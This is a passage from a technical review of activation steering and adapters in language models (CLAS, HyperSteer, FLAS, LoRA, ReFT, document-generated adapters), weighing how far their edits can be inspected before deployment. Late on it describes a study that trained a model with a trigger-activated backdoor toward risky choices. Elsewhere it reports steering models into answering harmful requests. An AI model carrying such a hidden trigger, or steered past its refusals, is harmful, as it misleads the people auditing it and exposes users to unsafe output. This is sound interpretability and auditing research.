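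The donor test is compatible with both explanations. It shows that the most effective push changes from text to text, but Shafran and Geva did not check whether the concept's own difference vector changes in the same way. It is therefore not yet clear whether predicting a local difference vector, as L2S does, will work on the inputs where a fixed vector fails.

### Why detection can survive

A probe can detect a concept in every context even when no single vector steers towards it in every context. In the earlier example, reading along (1, 0) works perfectly under both explanations, since honesty always adds 1 to the first number. The probe needs only one component that changes reliably with the concept. Steering also depends on how later layers process the steering vector, which the probe's training data don't measure.

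Shafran and Geva tested this by training *causal probes*, confined to directions that affect the output. They averaged the sensitivity matrix G over many texts and positions, kept the 128 most influential directions, and trained an ordinary linear probe within them. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. On a combined measure of concept expression and fluency, steering with the probe's direction scored 118 per cent higher in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama.

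Much of an ordinary probe therefore seems to lie along the causally idle directions described earlier. The gain also shows that the sensitive directions overlap between texts, since one averaged subspace worked for all of them. This qualifies the donor test, because a fixed vector can be improved considerably without adapting it to each input. However, causal probes often only matched the difference of means, so their main advantage is that a single direction can both detect a concept and steer towards it reasonably well.

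Further training can also change a concept's direction while leaving the concept linearly decodable. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly released version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The task was to distinguish 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions using the activation at the end of the prompt. A linear probe separated them perfectly in both versions, with an AUROC of 1.00 (0.5 is chance). But the difference-of-means directions before and after training had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453, and the probe directions 0.445.

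Nabi trained a new probe for each version, so the result shows that the information survived but not whether the old probe would still have worked. The distinction was also easy to detect. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.991, so the probes may have relied largely on vocabulary. The experiment compared two versions of a model, not two contexts within one model, and did not test steering. It does show that perfect detection doesn't guarantee a stable direction, so engineers should inspect a vector again after further training.

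## Experiments that keep the direction and vary the strength

The most cautious way to adapt an edit to its input is to keep the direction d and recompute only the coefficient, so that engineers can still examine d before deployment. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) do this with CLAS, the method in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, and state that it preserves the interpretability of the direction. Their controls make this claim hard to accept in full, because random directions also steer the model once the coefficient depends on the text.

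### Why one strength does not suit every text

There is an innocent reason to vary the coefficient, which is that different texts may need different amounts of the same concept. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive this for a simplified model that has learned the next-token probabilities of its training data exactly. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after example texts with the concept minus its average after texts without it. If p(z) is the unsteered probability, adding α times the difference of means gives

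p_α(z) = p(z)e^(αM(z)) / Σ_y p(y)e^(αM(y))

As α increases, a token gains probability while its M is above the current average and loses probability once the average passes it. Suppose "delighted", "pleased" and "table" have M values of 2, 1 and 0 and start at probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. "Pleased" peaks at 0.32 when α = 2.25, then falls to 0.06 at α = 5, where "delighted" has 0.94. In another text, where the three words start at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, "pleased" peaks earlier, at α = 0.9. In both texts, the combined probability of "delighted" and "pleased" keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

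The theory assumes that each concept has its own separate set of words, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues admit is unrealistic. But experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the shapes the theory predicts, with exceptions at strengths where punctuation dominated the output. At very large strengths, the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. For the concept as a whole, the strength claim holds fairly well until the text becomes incoherent, but the useful range of strengths varies from text to text.

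If that were the only reason to vary the coefficient, d would keep its meaning and a direction without meaning would gain nothing.

### How CLAS sets the coefficient

CLAS edits the activation at every layer and every token:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)d

Here c is the *sensing vector*, b is an offset, and c·h + b replaces the coefficient α. Each layer has its own c, b and d. If c = 0, each layer has a fixed coefficient, b. The coefficient can be any size and either positive or negative, so the edit can push along d at one token and against it at the next. In DSAS, the gate can only reduce a chosen strength.

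Training has two stages. The first finds d from labelled prompts, usually 200. The main experiments do this with a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a non-linear probe. It fits a classifier to the activations, measures how the classifier's output changes around each example, and sets d to the direction in which the output changes most.

The second stage freezes the model and d and trains c and b on ten pairs of a prompt x and a completion z. It minimises the usual next-token loss, summed over the pairs and over the tokens of each completion:

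L = −Σ log p(z_t | x, z_1, …, z_(t−1))

The prompts leave out the target behaviour or ask for its opposite, while the completions show the target behaviour. In one task, the prompt tells the model to answer a quiz question incorrectly and the completion answers it correctly. This loss has no term for the concept that d stands for, so any coefficients that make the ten completions more likely will lower it. For Qwen2.5-7B, training can adjust about 100,000 numbers in the sensing vectors.

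### What context adds

Hsu and colleagues tested four models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on eleven tasks, using 50 new prompts per task. The table below gives average accuracies in per cent. Within each column, the three methods in the "concept" rows use the same directions.

| Direction and strength | Qwen, 7B | Llama, 70B | Llama, 8B | Llama, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept, CLAS | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
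| Concept, DSAS | 67.7 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 49.0 |
| Concept, fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Random, CLAS | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| Single neuron, CLAS | 64.0 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| Random, fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |

CLAS beat fixed strength by 21 points on Qwen and by 8 to 14 on the Llama models. It also scored higher when d came from logistic regression or a difference of means. The comparison is slightly uneven because the fixed method uses one coefficient for the whole model, chosen by a grid search that scored finished answers. A further experiment fitted fixed coefficients with the same loss as CLAS. On Qwen, one shared coefficient scored 49.0, a separate one for each layer scored 54.3, and CLAS scored 86.5. Most of the gain therefore comes from letting the coefficient depend on the activation.

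DSAS also adapts its coefficient, but it did little better than a fixed one. Hsu and colleagues point out that its gate learns to detect when to steer, not to produce coefficients that steer well. This suggests that the benefit comes from training the coefficient on completed answers. With such training, the coefficient can come to reflect more than how much of a concept to add.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found a more mixed benefit from varying the strength. They learn a fixed vector jointly with a coefficient that varies by token, mainly by imitating how an instruction in the prompt changes the model's activations. For personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, varying the strength at one layer raised the trait score from 79.3 to 91.1 at equal coherence. With edits at every layer, constant strength scored 98.9 and varying strength 98.6, so adapting the strength to the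 context seems to matter little for these traits once every layer is edited. For instructions about format, varying the strength at one layer raised accuracy from 11.6 to 62.8 per cent in Phi-3-mini. With edits at every layer, this advantage shrank to 7 points, and in Mistral-7B constant strength was 8 points more accurate.

### Random directions and a single neuron

As a control, Hsu and colleagues replaced the concept direction at each layer with a random one and retrained the sensing vectors. In another version, they let the edit change only a single neuron, the first number in the activation.

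Steering Qwen along a random direction at fixed strength barely changes its average score, which is about 32 per cent without steering and 32.0 with it. With a trained coefficient, a random direction raises the score to 72.4 per cent, higher than the concept direction at fixed strength. On the Llama models, random directions with a trained coefficient scored 5 to 11 points lower than the concept direction at fixed strength. In all four models, however, they achieved between two-thirds and three-quarters of the full CLAS improvement over the unsteered score.

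The results for each task are more informative than the averages. The second column below gives the advantage of CLAS over fixed strength with the concept direction. The other columns give its improvement over the unsteered model with each kind of direction. All figures are percentage points, averaged over the four models.

| Target behaviour | Gain over fixed strength | Concept direction | Random direction | Single neuron |
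|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring an order to repeat a sentence | 35.3 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 91.8 |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 34.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Translating into Chinese and French | 21.8 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 57.3 |
| Correct quiz answers | 21.0 | 57.0 | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| Answering harmful requests | 18.3 | 71.5 | 26.8 | 40.8 |
| Short first-person summaries | 9.0 | 33.0 | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Writing C++ code | 5.5 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 49.8 |
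| Following instructions without the chat format | 3.0 | 22.3 | 2.0 | −5.8 |
| Turning film reviews positive | 1.5 | 76.5 | 36.5 | 33.8 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −0.5 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| Complex vocabulary | −4.8 | 70.3 | 7.0 | 10.8 |

In Hsu and colleagues' table, a random direction worked about as well as the concept direction on the four tasks where context helped most. The concept direction mattered most on complex vocabulary, where a fixed coefficient was already enough. Scores varied a great deal between models, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 70 and 7 is too large to be noise. Hsu and colleagues say that context helps on the more complex tasks, but these results suggest a different description.

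It is not very surprising that a random direction has some effect. Shafran and Geva found that random vectors move the output about half as strongly as difference-of-means vectors. CLAS also has one direction for each of Qwen's 28 layers and can amplify or reverse each one.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar result with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They froze one part at random values, or kept the directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Training one part can compensate for an arbitrary choice in another, so a good score does not show that the arbitrary part is meaningful.

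Which part of the intervention needs training seems to depend on the task. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that adapters need a trained output side, while a random input side is often sufficient. The CLAS control reverses this arrangement and works on about half of the tasks. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in image generators, input-dependent weights gave no detectable advantage over fixed steering vectors. The fixed vectors raised an image-preference score by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same length lowered it by 4.7. Making images look better may require much the same change for every input, in which case varying the coefficient would not help.

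### A worked example with "yes" and "no"

In an invented example, a model's activation has three numbers. The first is 1 if the right answer to a question is "yes" and −1 if it is "no". The model answers "yes" when the second number is positive and "no" when it is negative. The third affects other behaviour. The prompt is an instruction to answer wrongly, so the second number starts out as the opposite of the first.

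Let d = (0, 1, 0), a direction that only favours "yes" over "no". The table compares a fixed coefficient of 2 with CLAS, which uses the sensing vector c = (2, 0, 0) and no offset.

| Right answer | Activation | After the fixed edit | After CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 1, 0), "yes" | (1, 1, 0), "yes" |
| No | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 3, 0), "yes" | (−1, −1, 0), "no" |

With the fixed coefficient, the model always answers "yes" and is right half the time. CLAS makes it right every time with the same direction d. The coefficient c is 2 when the right answer is "yes" and −2 when it is "no", so all the information about which answer is right comes from c.

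An engineer who examined only d would accurately describe it as a push towards "yes", but could not tell that the complete edit makes the model truthful. "Truthfulness" would be the wrong name for d, even if steering with it produced true answers.

A random direction can also work. With d = (0, −0.2, 0.98) and c = (−10, 0, 0), the activations become (1, 1, −9.8) and (−1, −1, 9.8), and both answers are right. However, the coefficient has to be five times larger, and nearly all of the change is in the third number, where it may disturb something else.

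Hsu and colleagues found one case in which random directions disturbed the models more than the concept direction did. When they steered models towards step-by-step mathematics, average accuracy over all eleven tasks fell by 11 to 13 points with random directions, but changed by between −7 and +1 points with the concept direction. When they steered Llama-3.1-70B towards refusal, however, the concept direction caused the larger drop, 30 points compared with 10 for random directions.

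The example shows how an arbitrary direction can succeed, but it doesn't show that CLAS works this way. Adding a random direction at an early layer might instead cause later layers to activate the model's own representation of the concept. On the quiz task, the edit might cancel the instruction to answer wrongly, using a coefficient that doesn't depend on which answer is right. The control does show that d's label cannot explain the edit on these tasks, since directions with no label do equally well. On complex vocabulary and summaries, the concept direction clearly adds something that random ones don't, so its label may still be part of the explanation there.

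### How well the directions detect concepts

Hsu and colleagues reply that random directions steer worse on average and are unreliable *monitors* (detectors of the concept). To test this, they projected the activation at the last token of each prompt onto d and fitted a simple classifier to the result. They did the same with the output directions of LoRA and ReFT adapters trained on the ten completions. The ranges below cover the four models. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

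| Direction | Accuracy averaged over layers | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 93.0–97.2 | 97.9–99.4 |
| LoRA | 69.8–74.4 | 89.6–97.4 |
| ReFT | 68.2–73.8 | 88.8–96.2 |
| Random | 65.8–68.4 | 86.9–94.8 |

The concept directions clearly outperform the adapters, but they had a large advantage because the first stage of training selected them to predict these same labels, while the adapters were trained without labels. The gap is much smaller at the best layer, although choosing the best of many layers inflates a weak direction's score.

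For nine of the eleven tasks, the label records only which of two fixed wordings surrounds the prompt. In the summary task, one wording ends in "TL;DR:" and the other in "Elaborate:", so a detector can tell them apart with little use of the concept of a summary. The other two tasks, separating harmful from harmless requests, are harder and closer to real monitoring. The detection claim still holds on them, though scores are lower than on the other nine. The concept directions averaged 79 to 92 per cent over layers, compared with 54 to 69 per cent for LoRA and ReFT.

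A direction can detect a property accurately and still be named after the wrong one. For example, Hsu and colleagues use a direction that was trained to detect harmless requests to make models answer harmful ones.

The comparison with adapters also tests only each adapter's output direction, d. The version of ReFT in these experiments has the same form as CLAS, (w·h + b)d, but it also trains d, and its natural detector would be the input vector w. Since the two edits have the same form, the difference in interpretability comes from how CLAS obtains d.

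Fixing the direction d in advance seems to help when examples are scarce. For harmful requests, the ten training completions contained only the opening of an answer. LoRA and ReFT scored 2 per cent or less, and in a sample output both kept repeating the opening line, while CLAS wrote a full answer. But with 100 examples, ReFT averaged 87.5 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and CLAS averaged 82.7 per cent.

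The trained output directions were nearly orthogonal to the concept directions. The average absolute cosine between them was 0.01 to 0.05, compared with about 0.013 expected for two random directions in Qwen's activation space. Yet Hsu and colleagues note that all the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks. Their reply therefore defends the detection claim but neither strengthens nor weakens the mechanism claim.

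### What the coefficients depend on

If the task information is in c, engineers need to inspect c most. Hsu and colleagues publish no analysis of the sensing vectors. Their appendices report detection scores and cosines only for output directions, though projecting activations onto c would have been just as easy.

One of their experiments shows how much a sensing vector can add. They asked models to write two edited versions of a document and one exact copy, each in its own field of a structured output. Using a single sentiment direction at each layer, CLAS made the first version negative and the second positive, and left the copy almost perfect. No fixed coefficient could do this, because the coefficient has to change with the field the model is writing. An engineer would have no reason to expect that from the sentiment direction alone.

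In two examples of steering towards sycophancy, Heyman and Vandeputte found that the edit was strongest at sentence boundaries and at "branching points", where the answer could become more or less flattering. Their coefficient can never be negative, so unlike CLAS it cannot reverse the vector from token to token. It can still switch the vector on and off, which would be enough to solve a yes-or-no task if the model answered "no" by default. Hsu and colleagues object that learning the direction together with the coefficient loses interpretability, but a map of where the edit acts is evidence about the coefficient, which Hsu and colleagues omit from their own analysis.

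Two recent papers interpret the input and output sides of adapters together. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) interprets each part of an adapter as a condition direction, which determines when and how strongly it acts, and a steering direction, which it adds. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) interprets the input and output vectors of small adapters, then checks the input interpretation against the trigger the adapter responds to and the output interpretation against the behaviour it produces. These interpretations matched the target of a different adapter in at most 2 per cent of cases, so they were specific to each adapter. Reversing the signs of both vectors leaves such an adapter unchanged, and the paper kept whichever sign matched the known target better, so its success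 rates are upper bounds.

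## What inspection of trained generators and adapters has found

CLAS uses a fixed direction d, which an engineer can inspect before deployment. A trained generator has no such direction because it computes the whole edit from a description of the concept, the prompt, or both. An engineer can still run it on many inputs and examine the resulting vectors. Researchers have done this for two steering generators, HyperSteer and FLAS, and for several kinds of adapter. Some of them produce edits that vary much less than their design allows. Where the edits do vary, the measurements rarely show how much of the variation affects the output.

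### How AxBench scores an edit

HyperSteer and FLAS learned from the same data and took the same kind of test. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark from lists of concepts, each with a short description such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote training answers that express each concept. In the test, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions per concept. GPT-4o-mini then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

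3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while ratings of 2, 2 and 0 give nothing. For most methods, the tester picks the best coefficient for each concept on half of the instructions and scores the other half.

A steered answer can score well and still be poor. In an example from Jin and colleagues, FLAS steered a small model towards "numerical references or identifiers" while it explained why city dwellers cannot see the stars. The answer included statistics that appear to be invented, such as a count of 181,000 artificial lights attributed to a US government agency. It scored 1.2, while the sensible unsteered explanation scored 0 because it lacked the concept.

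GPT-4o-mini both generated the training answers and judged the outputs. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, suspect that it may favour text like its own. If so, a method trained to reproduce those answers has an advantage over a difference of means, which is not trained to reproduce them.

In the smaller test model, Gemma-2-2B, a difference of means scored 0.178 and directions from sparse autoencoders scored 0.151, while putting an instruction in the prompt scored 0.731. The low scores depend partly on how researchers choose the vectors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought sparse autoencoders close to the benchmark's LoRA score by using labelled data to select and name the autoencoders' features.

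### HyperSteer: a vector for each concept and prompt

HyperSteer is a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs a vector or set of weights for use inside another network. It starts as a copy of the language model with some later layers removed. It takes a description of the concept as input and converts its own final activation into a steering vector, which goes into the frozen language model at layer 20 and every token position. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to make the steered model more likely to write the GPT-4o-mini answers.

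Sun and colleagues built three versions that differ in how much input they can read. In the table, "familiar" concepts are those that appeared in training with other prompts.

| Version | What the hypernetwork reads | Unseen concepts, 2B model | Familiar concepts, 2B model | Unseen concepts, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | The description | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 |
| In context | The description and the text of the prompt | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 |
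| Cross-attention | The description and the model's activations on the prompt | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 |
| Prompting, for comparison | | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 |

The no-context version produces one fixed direction per concept, so all five claims apply to its output. On familiar concepts, it did about as well as ReFT-r1 (0.509), an adapter that must be trained separately for each concept. The version with access to the prompt did much better.

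This suggests that the best direction depends on the prompt, but some of HyperSteer's gain may come from varying the vector's length. The no-context version outputs a vector of length 1, and a separate calculation sets one strength per concept. The other two versions set both direction and length for each prompt. In the CLAS experiments, varying the coefficient alone produced large gains. Sun and colleagues do not separate the effects of direction and length.

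The hypernetwork's size seems to matter less than its input. In a smaller test on ten unseen concepts, a two-layer cross-attention version scored 0.549, compared with 0.623 for the 20-layer version and 0.340 for the no-context version trained on the same objective.

Sun and colleagues used the trained generator to produce 2,500 vectors, 250 for each of ten unseen concepts, and measured the cosines between them. Vectors for the same concept were closely aligned. Vectors for different concepts were also somewhat similar, which they attribute to shared prompt templates and linguistic structure. This similarity between concepts was much weaker in the no-context version, which does not take the prompt as input. They also looked for further geometric structure among the vectors for a single concept but found none. They think the test prompts may have been too alike for any to appear.

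So a generator that can produce a different direction for every prompt mostly stays near one direction per concept. That is encouraging for inspection, since the average vector for a concept would be a reasonable place to start. But it also makes the benefit of conditioning the vector on the prompt harder to explain. Either much of the benefit comes from variation in the vector's length, or small differences in direction have large effects.

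Vectors with high cosine similarity can still differ substantially. The paper shows the similarities as a heat map, so the 0.9 used here is invented. If vectors of equal length had an average pairwise cosine of 0.9, each would lie about 18 degrees from their average, and the part that varies with the prompt would be about a third as long as the whole vector. Whether this part matters depends on the Jacobian, which the cosines don't account for. Sun and colleagues report no score for steering with the average vector alone.

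Vectors for the same concept can also be similar because they share a component unrelated to that concept. All the training answers come from GPT-4o-mini, so a general push towards its style would lower the training loss for every concept. Such a push would raise the cosines both within and between concepts. Subtracting the average of all 2,500 vectors from each one before comparing them would show how much similarity is left.

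### FLAS: an edit in several steps

HyperSteer adds one vector to every token of a text. FLAS computes a separate edit for each token and does so in steps, recalculating the direction after each one. It treats steering as movement over a made-up time t:

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

Here c is the description of the concept, and v, the *velocity field*, is a small trained network that gives the direction and speed of movement at each activation. The total time T controls the strength. In practice FLAS divides T into N equal steps and applies

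h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, kT/N, c)

starting from the original activation h₀. The later layers of the language model receive only the result, h_N. If v always returned the same vector d, this would reduce to ordinary steering with α = T.

The network uses cross-attention to access the description and can also access earlier tokens in the text. It has 97.6 million trainable parameters for the 2-billion-parameter model, compared with about 2.6 billion for HyperSteer. With N = 3 and T = 2 for every concept, it scored 1.015 on unseen concepts in the 2B model and 1.113 in the 9B model.

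FLAS's lead over prompting is large in the 2B model (1.015 against 0.762) and small in the 9B model (1.113 against 1.091). Jin and colleagues tested 100 concepts, and their resampling in the 2B model shows that the choice of concepts can move the average by almost 0.04 in either direction. The prompting scores also come from earlier papers, whose list of unseen concepts is not public. The two methods therefore perform about equally well in the 9B model. On the other hand, FLAS used one strength throughout, while most of its rivals had theirs tuned for each concept.

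The strength claim also holds fairly well for FLAS. As T rose to 4, twice the longest time used in training, the average concept rating in the 2B model kept rising, reaching 1.33, but fluency fell to 0.85.

### Where the bend comes from

Jin and colleagues also used the velocity field to study activation space, recording ten-step paths for 60 concepts and averaging them over the tokens of each answer. Every path started in much the same direction, turned sharply, and then moved into a region specific to its concept. At T = 2 and T = 3, the late steps had cosines above 0.7 with one another but below 0.25 with the early steps. The method scored 0.837 with one step and 0.970 with two, and using more than three gave no significant gain. The researchers conclude that good steering needs curved, multi-step edits that vary by token, and that earlier ideas about the geometry of activation space may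 be incomplete.

FLAS's path does bend, but the bend may be a property of the generator rather than of the language model. Suppose a two-step edit moves an activation from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). A function that adds (1, 1) at once gives the later layers the same activation, so the text is the same. FLAS was trained on its outputs, and its path is one successful way to compute an edit. Many other paths could end at the same place, and many endpoints could have the same effect, by the null-space argument above.

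This objection is partly answered by the range of T used in training, which was 0.5 to 2. Points along a long path roughly match the endpoints of shorter ones, which did have to produce good text, so the path after t = 0.5 gives some evidence about which activations work at different strengths. In a ten-step path with T = 2, however, the first two steps end at t = 0.2 and t = 0.4, earlier than any endpoint used in training, so a bend there would lack this support.

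The training objective also encourages a bend of this shape. Besides the usual next-token loss, it penalizes the cosine between the velocities of different concepts, but only at the last step. Since nothing pushes the early steps apart, one would expect the paths to start together and separate at the end. Jin and colleagues added the penalty because the field could otherwise collapse early in training to one direction for all concepts. Removing it lowered the score to 0.932. Paths from the version trained without the penalty would show how much of the bend it creates, but they published none.

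The network also receives time t as an input, so it can change direction after a certain time regardless of the activation h. Curvature in activation space should make the direction depend on h, and one could measure that dependence by holding t constant.

The drop to 0.837 with one step is also ambiguous, because three steps apply the same network three times and so make the computation deeper. Jin and colleagues found that stacking two or three networks did not help with three steps, but they did not try stacking three networks with one step. If that version matched the full score, depth rather than curvature would explain the loss. Even the one-step version beat HyperSteer by 0.229, more than half of FLAS's total lead of 0.407.

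A more direct test of curvature would move part of the way along the straight line from h₀ to h_N and compare the resulting text with text from the curved path at the same concept rating. If the straight-line edits damaged fluency more, the curve would reflect something about the language model.

Across pairs of tokens in the same text, the average cosine between FLAS's complete edits was 0.294. If the edits were equally long, their average would account for only about 29 per cent of their squared length, so no single vector summarises what FLAS does to a text, and inspecting the edit at one token isn't enough. This doesn't show that good steering requires such variation, since some of it may lie in directions that the output ignores at those tokens. Robertson and colleagues found fixed vectors that did nearly as well as prompting on some concepts, which also counts against a general requirement.

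### LoRA and ReFT as functions of the activation

An adapter is a small trained component added to a frozen model. People usually think of LoRA, the most common kind, as a change to the weights, but it is also an intervention function. Suppose a layer multiplies its input z by a weight matrix W. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the output changes from Wz to Wz + BAz. The added vector is

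g(z) = BAz = (a₁·z)b₁ + … + (a_r·z)b_r

where a_i is a row of A, b_i is a column of B, and r is the *rank*, often between 8 and 64. Each term reads the input along a_i and writes the result along b_i. With r = 1, this is the CLAS edit without its offset, except that training sets the output direction as well. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), which concerns image generators, uses the same reading. An input perpendicular to all the directions that the adapter reads gets no edit at all.

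For r above 1, the individual pairs a_i and b_i have no fixed meaning, because replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix M, can change every pair without changing any edit. It is better to inspect the product BA, or the vectors g(z) on real text.

ReFT edits the activation directly. In its standard form,

g(h) = Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R has r perpendicular rows of length 1, and W and b here are trained parts of the adapter. The adapter takes the activation's r coordinates along those rows, Rh, and replaces them with new values, Wh + b. The size of the edit can depend on anything in h, but the edit always stays within the same r dimensions.

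ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, uses one vector w both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. It detects the concept by the reading max(0, w·h), and in training it adds w to every token with a strength equal to the average of the k largest readings in the text. In the test, each concept gets one strength, so ReFT-r1 becomes a fixed direction. Its training ties detection to steering, unlike that of the adapters in the CLAS comparison, whose output directions were much weaker monitors than the concept directions.

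### When an adapter adds one constant vector

The formulas show what an adapter could do. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined some trained adapters in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* and found that the adapters' effects depended surprisingly little on the input.

In *out-of-context reasoning*, a fine-tuned model acts on something its training examples imply but never state. In one task, the model learns to pick the risky option in many scenarios, though no option is labeled as risky. When asked about itself later, it describes itself as a risk-taker. In another task, it learns the distances between "City 12345" and various real cities, then answers questions that require knowing which city the codename stands for.

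Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on a single layer of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vectors the adapters added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example about risk and 20 from a passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. Although the added vectors could vary across 64 dimensions, almost every pair had an absolute cosine close to 1, so the adapters added nearly the same direction, up to sign, to both texts.

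LoRA has no offset, but it can still behave like a constant if its inputs have a large part in common. For example, the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1) both have a dot product of 1 with a = (0.1, 0), so the adapter adds the same output vector b for each.

However, because these cosines are absolute values, they show only that the adapter adds a constant direction, as in CLAS, not a constant vector. They would be the same if the adapter added b to one token and −b to the next, or if its strength varied widely. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged the added vectors, fixed the strength at its average, and steered with the result. On a task about identifying the function 3x + 2, this fixed vector reproduced most of the adapter's effect and matched it at some early layers, but its performance varied more and it generalised less well.

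The vector extracted for the risk task was partly readable. Wang and colleagues compared it with the word vectors the model uses to score its next token. For an adapter trained on safe choices, the ten closest tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, but also "clarinet". For the adapter that had learned Tokyo under a codename, the closest tokens made no sense.

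They then trained steering vectors directly, with no adapter, and these also produced out-of-context reasoning. The trained vectors lacked two properties one might expect of a concept vector. For tasks with codenames, they had very low cosines with the obvious candidate, the average activation on the real name minus that on the codename, even though both worked in early layers. Five training runs for the same function with different random seeds also gave vectors with low cosines to one another. Wang and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons for the vectors inside the LoRA adapters.

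Part of the disagreement between seeds may be left over from initialization. Each vector started as a random vector of length 1, and no penalty shrank unused components, so any component that did not affect the output kept its starting value. If two runs learned the same useful part, also of length 1, and kept random parts perpendicular to it and to each other, their cosine would be only 0.5. With a useful part of length 3, it would be 0.9. So the low cosines do not show that the runs learned different mechanisms.

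Wang and colleagues trained a model to have a *backdoor*, a behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The model had to choose riskily when the trigger was present and safely when it was absent. Surprisingly, adding a single fixed vector at the last token, whether or not the trigger appeared, was enough to produce this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The researchers tentatively suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries so that they pick up information from the trigger. When they restored the original queries from an early layer onwards, the backdoor stopped working.

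This is a direct counterexample to the inspect-once claim. The edit was identical on every input but had opposite effects on two kinds of input, and nothing in the vector's name or numbers indicated a trigger. Behaviour can therefore depend on the input even when the edit does not. In this case, a constant edit would be harder to audit than a gated one with a visible condition.

It is unclear how far the main result extends. In the tasks tested, a single general idea, such as risk, helps on every example. On the city and function tasks, adapters trained on all layers failed to generalise, so the constant-vector account covers only single-layer adapters there. Fixed coefficients fell far short on many of CLAS's tasks, and an adapter that solved those would have to use its input. It is still worth checking whether an adapter is a complicated function before treating it as one.

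### Adapters generated from a description or a document

A hypernetwork can also generate an adapter. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained one to turn a task description into a complete LoRA in a single pass. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained one to turn a document into a LoRA, so that a model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Training minimises the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with the document in its prompt and its probabilities with only the adapter. On a reading test, the model with only the adapter reached 82.5 per cent of its score with the document in the prompt.

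In such a system, the document determines A and B, and then each token's activation determines BAz. An engineer can inspect the adapter once A and B are set, before anyone asks a question, which is impossible with FLAS. *MoEGen* (2026) lacks this advantage because it generates a new LoRA for every input.

The field has grown quickly. *vSFT* (2026) lists successors that absorb code repositories and agents' skills, and uses generated adapters to update an agent from a supervisor's comments. Very little of this work examines what the adapters contain. For Text-to-LoRA, Charakorn and colleagues show a two-dimensional map of the hypernetwork's activations as a sign that it tailors adapters to tasks. *SHINE* (2026), which also generates adapters from documents, cites an analysis of conflicts between generated adapters and the underlying model. The two most informative studies measure geometry.

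*Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) generated adapters for 500 encyclopedia passages and compared their complete weight changes, BA, because different pairs of B and A can give the same product. It also trained ordinary LoRAs on the same passages as a control.

| Adapter | Model | Average cosine between passages | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Qwen3-8B | 0.888 | 209.4 |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Gemma2-2B | 0.144 | 30.2 |
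| LoRA trained on the passage | Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 8.5 |
| LoRA trained on questions about it | Qwen3-8B | 0.025 | 6.1 |

SHINE's adapters, like the constant LoRA vectors, are nearly the same whatever the input, but the part that varies is still large. Their average cosine across documents is 0.888, so roughly 11 per cent of their squared length varies with the document. Because the adapters are so large, that part has a length of about 70, which is about eight times the length of an entire LoRA trained on the passage in the ordinary way.

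The question-answering results confirm that the small part of the adapter that varies between documents matters, because it holds the facts. SHINE scored 56.8 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer when it used the right adapter for each question. When Yang and colleagues instead used the plain average of ten documents' adapters, the score fell to 24.7, even though the figures above imply that this average should have a cosine of about 0.95 with each of the ten. HyperSteer's vectors are also highly similar within a concept, but that does not make their remaining differences unimportant.

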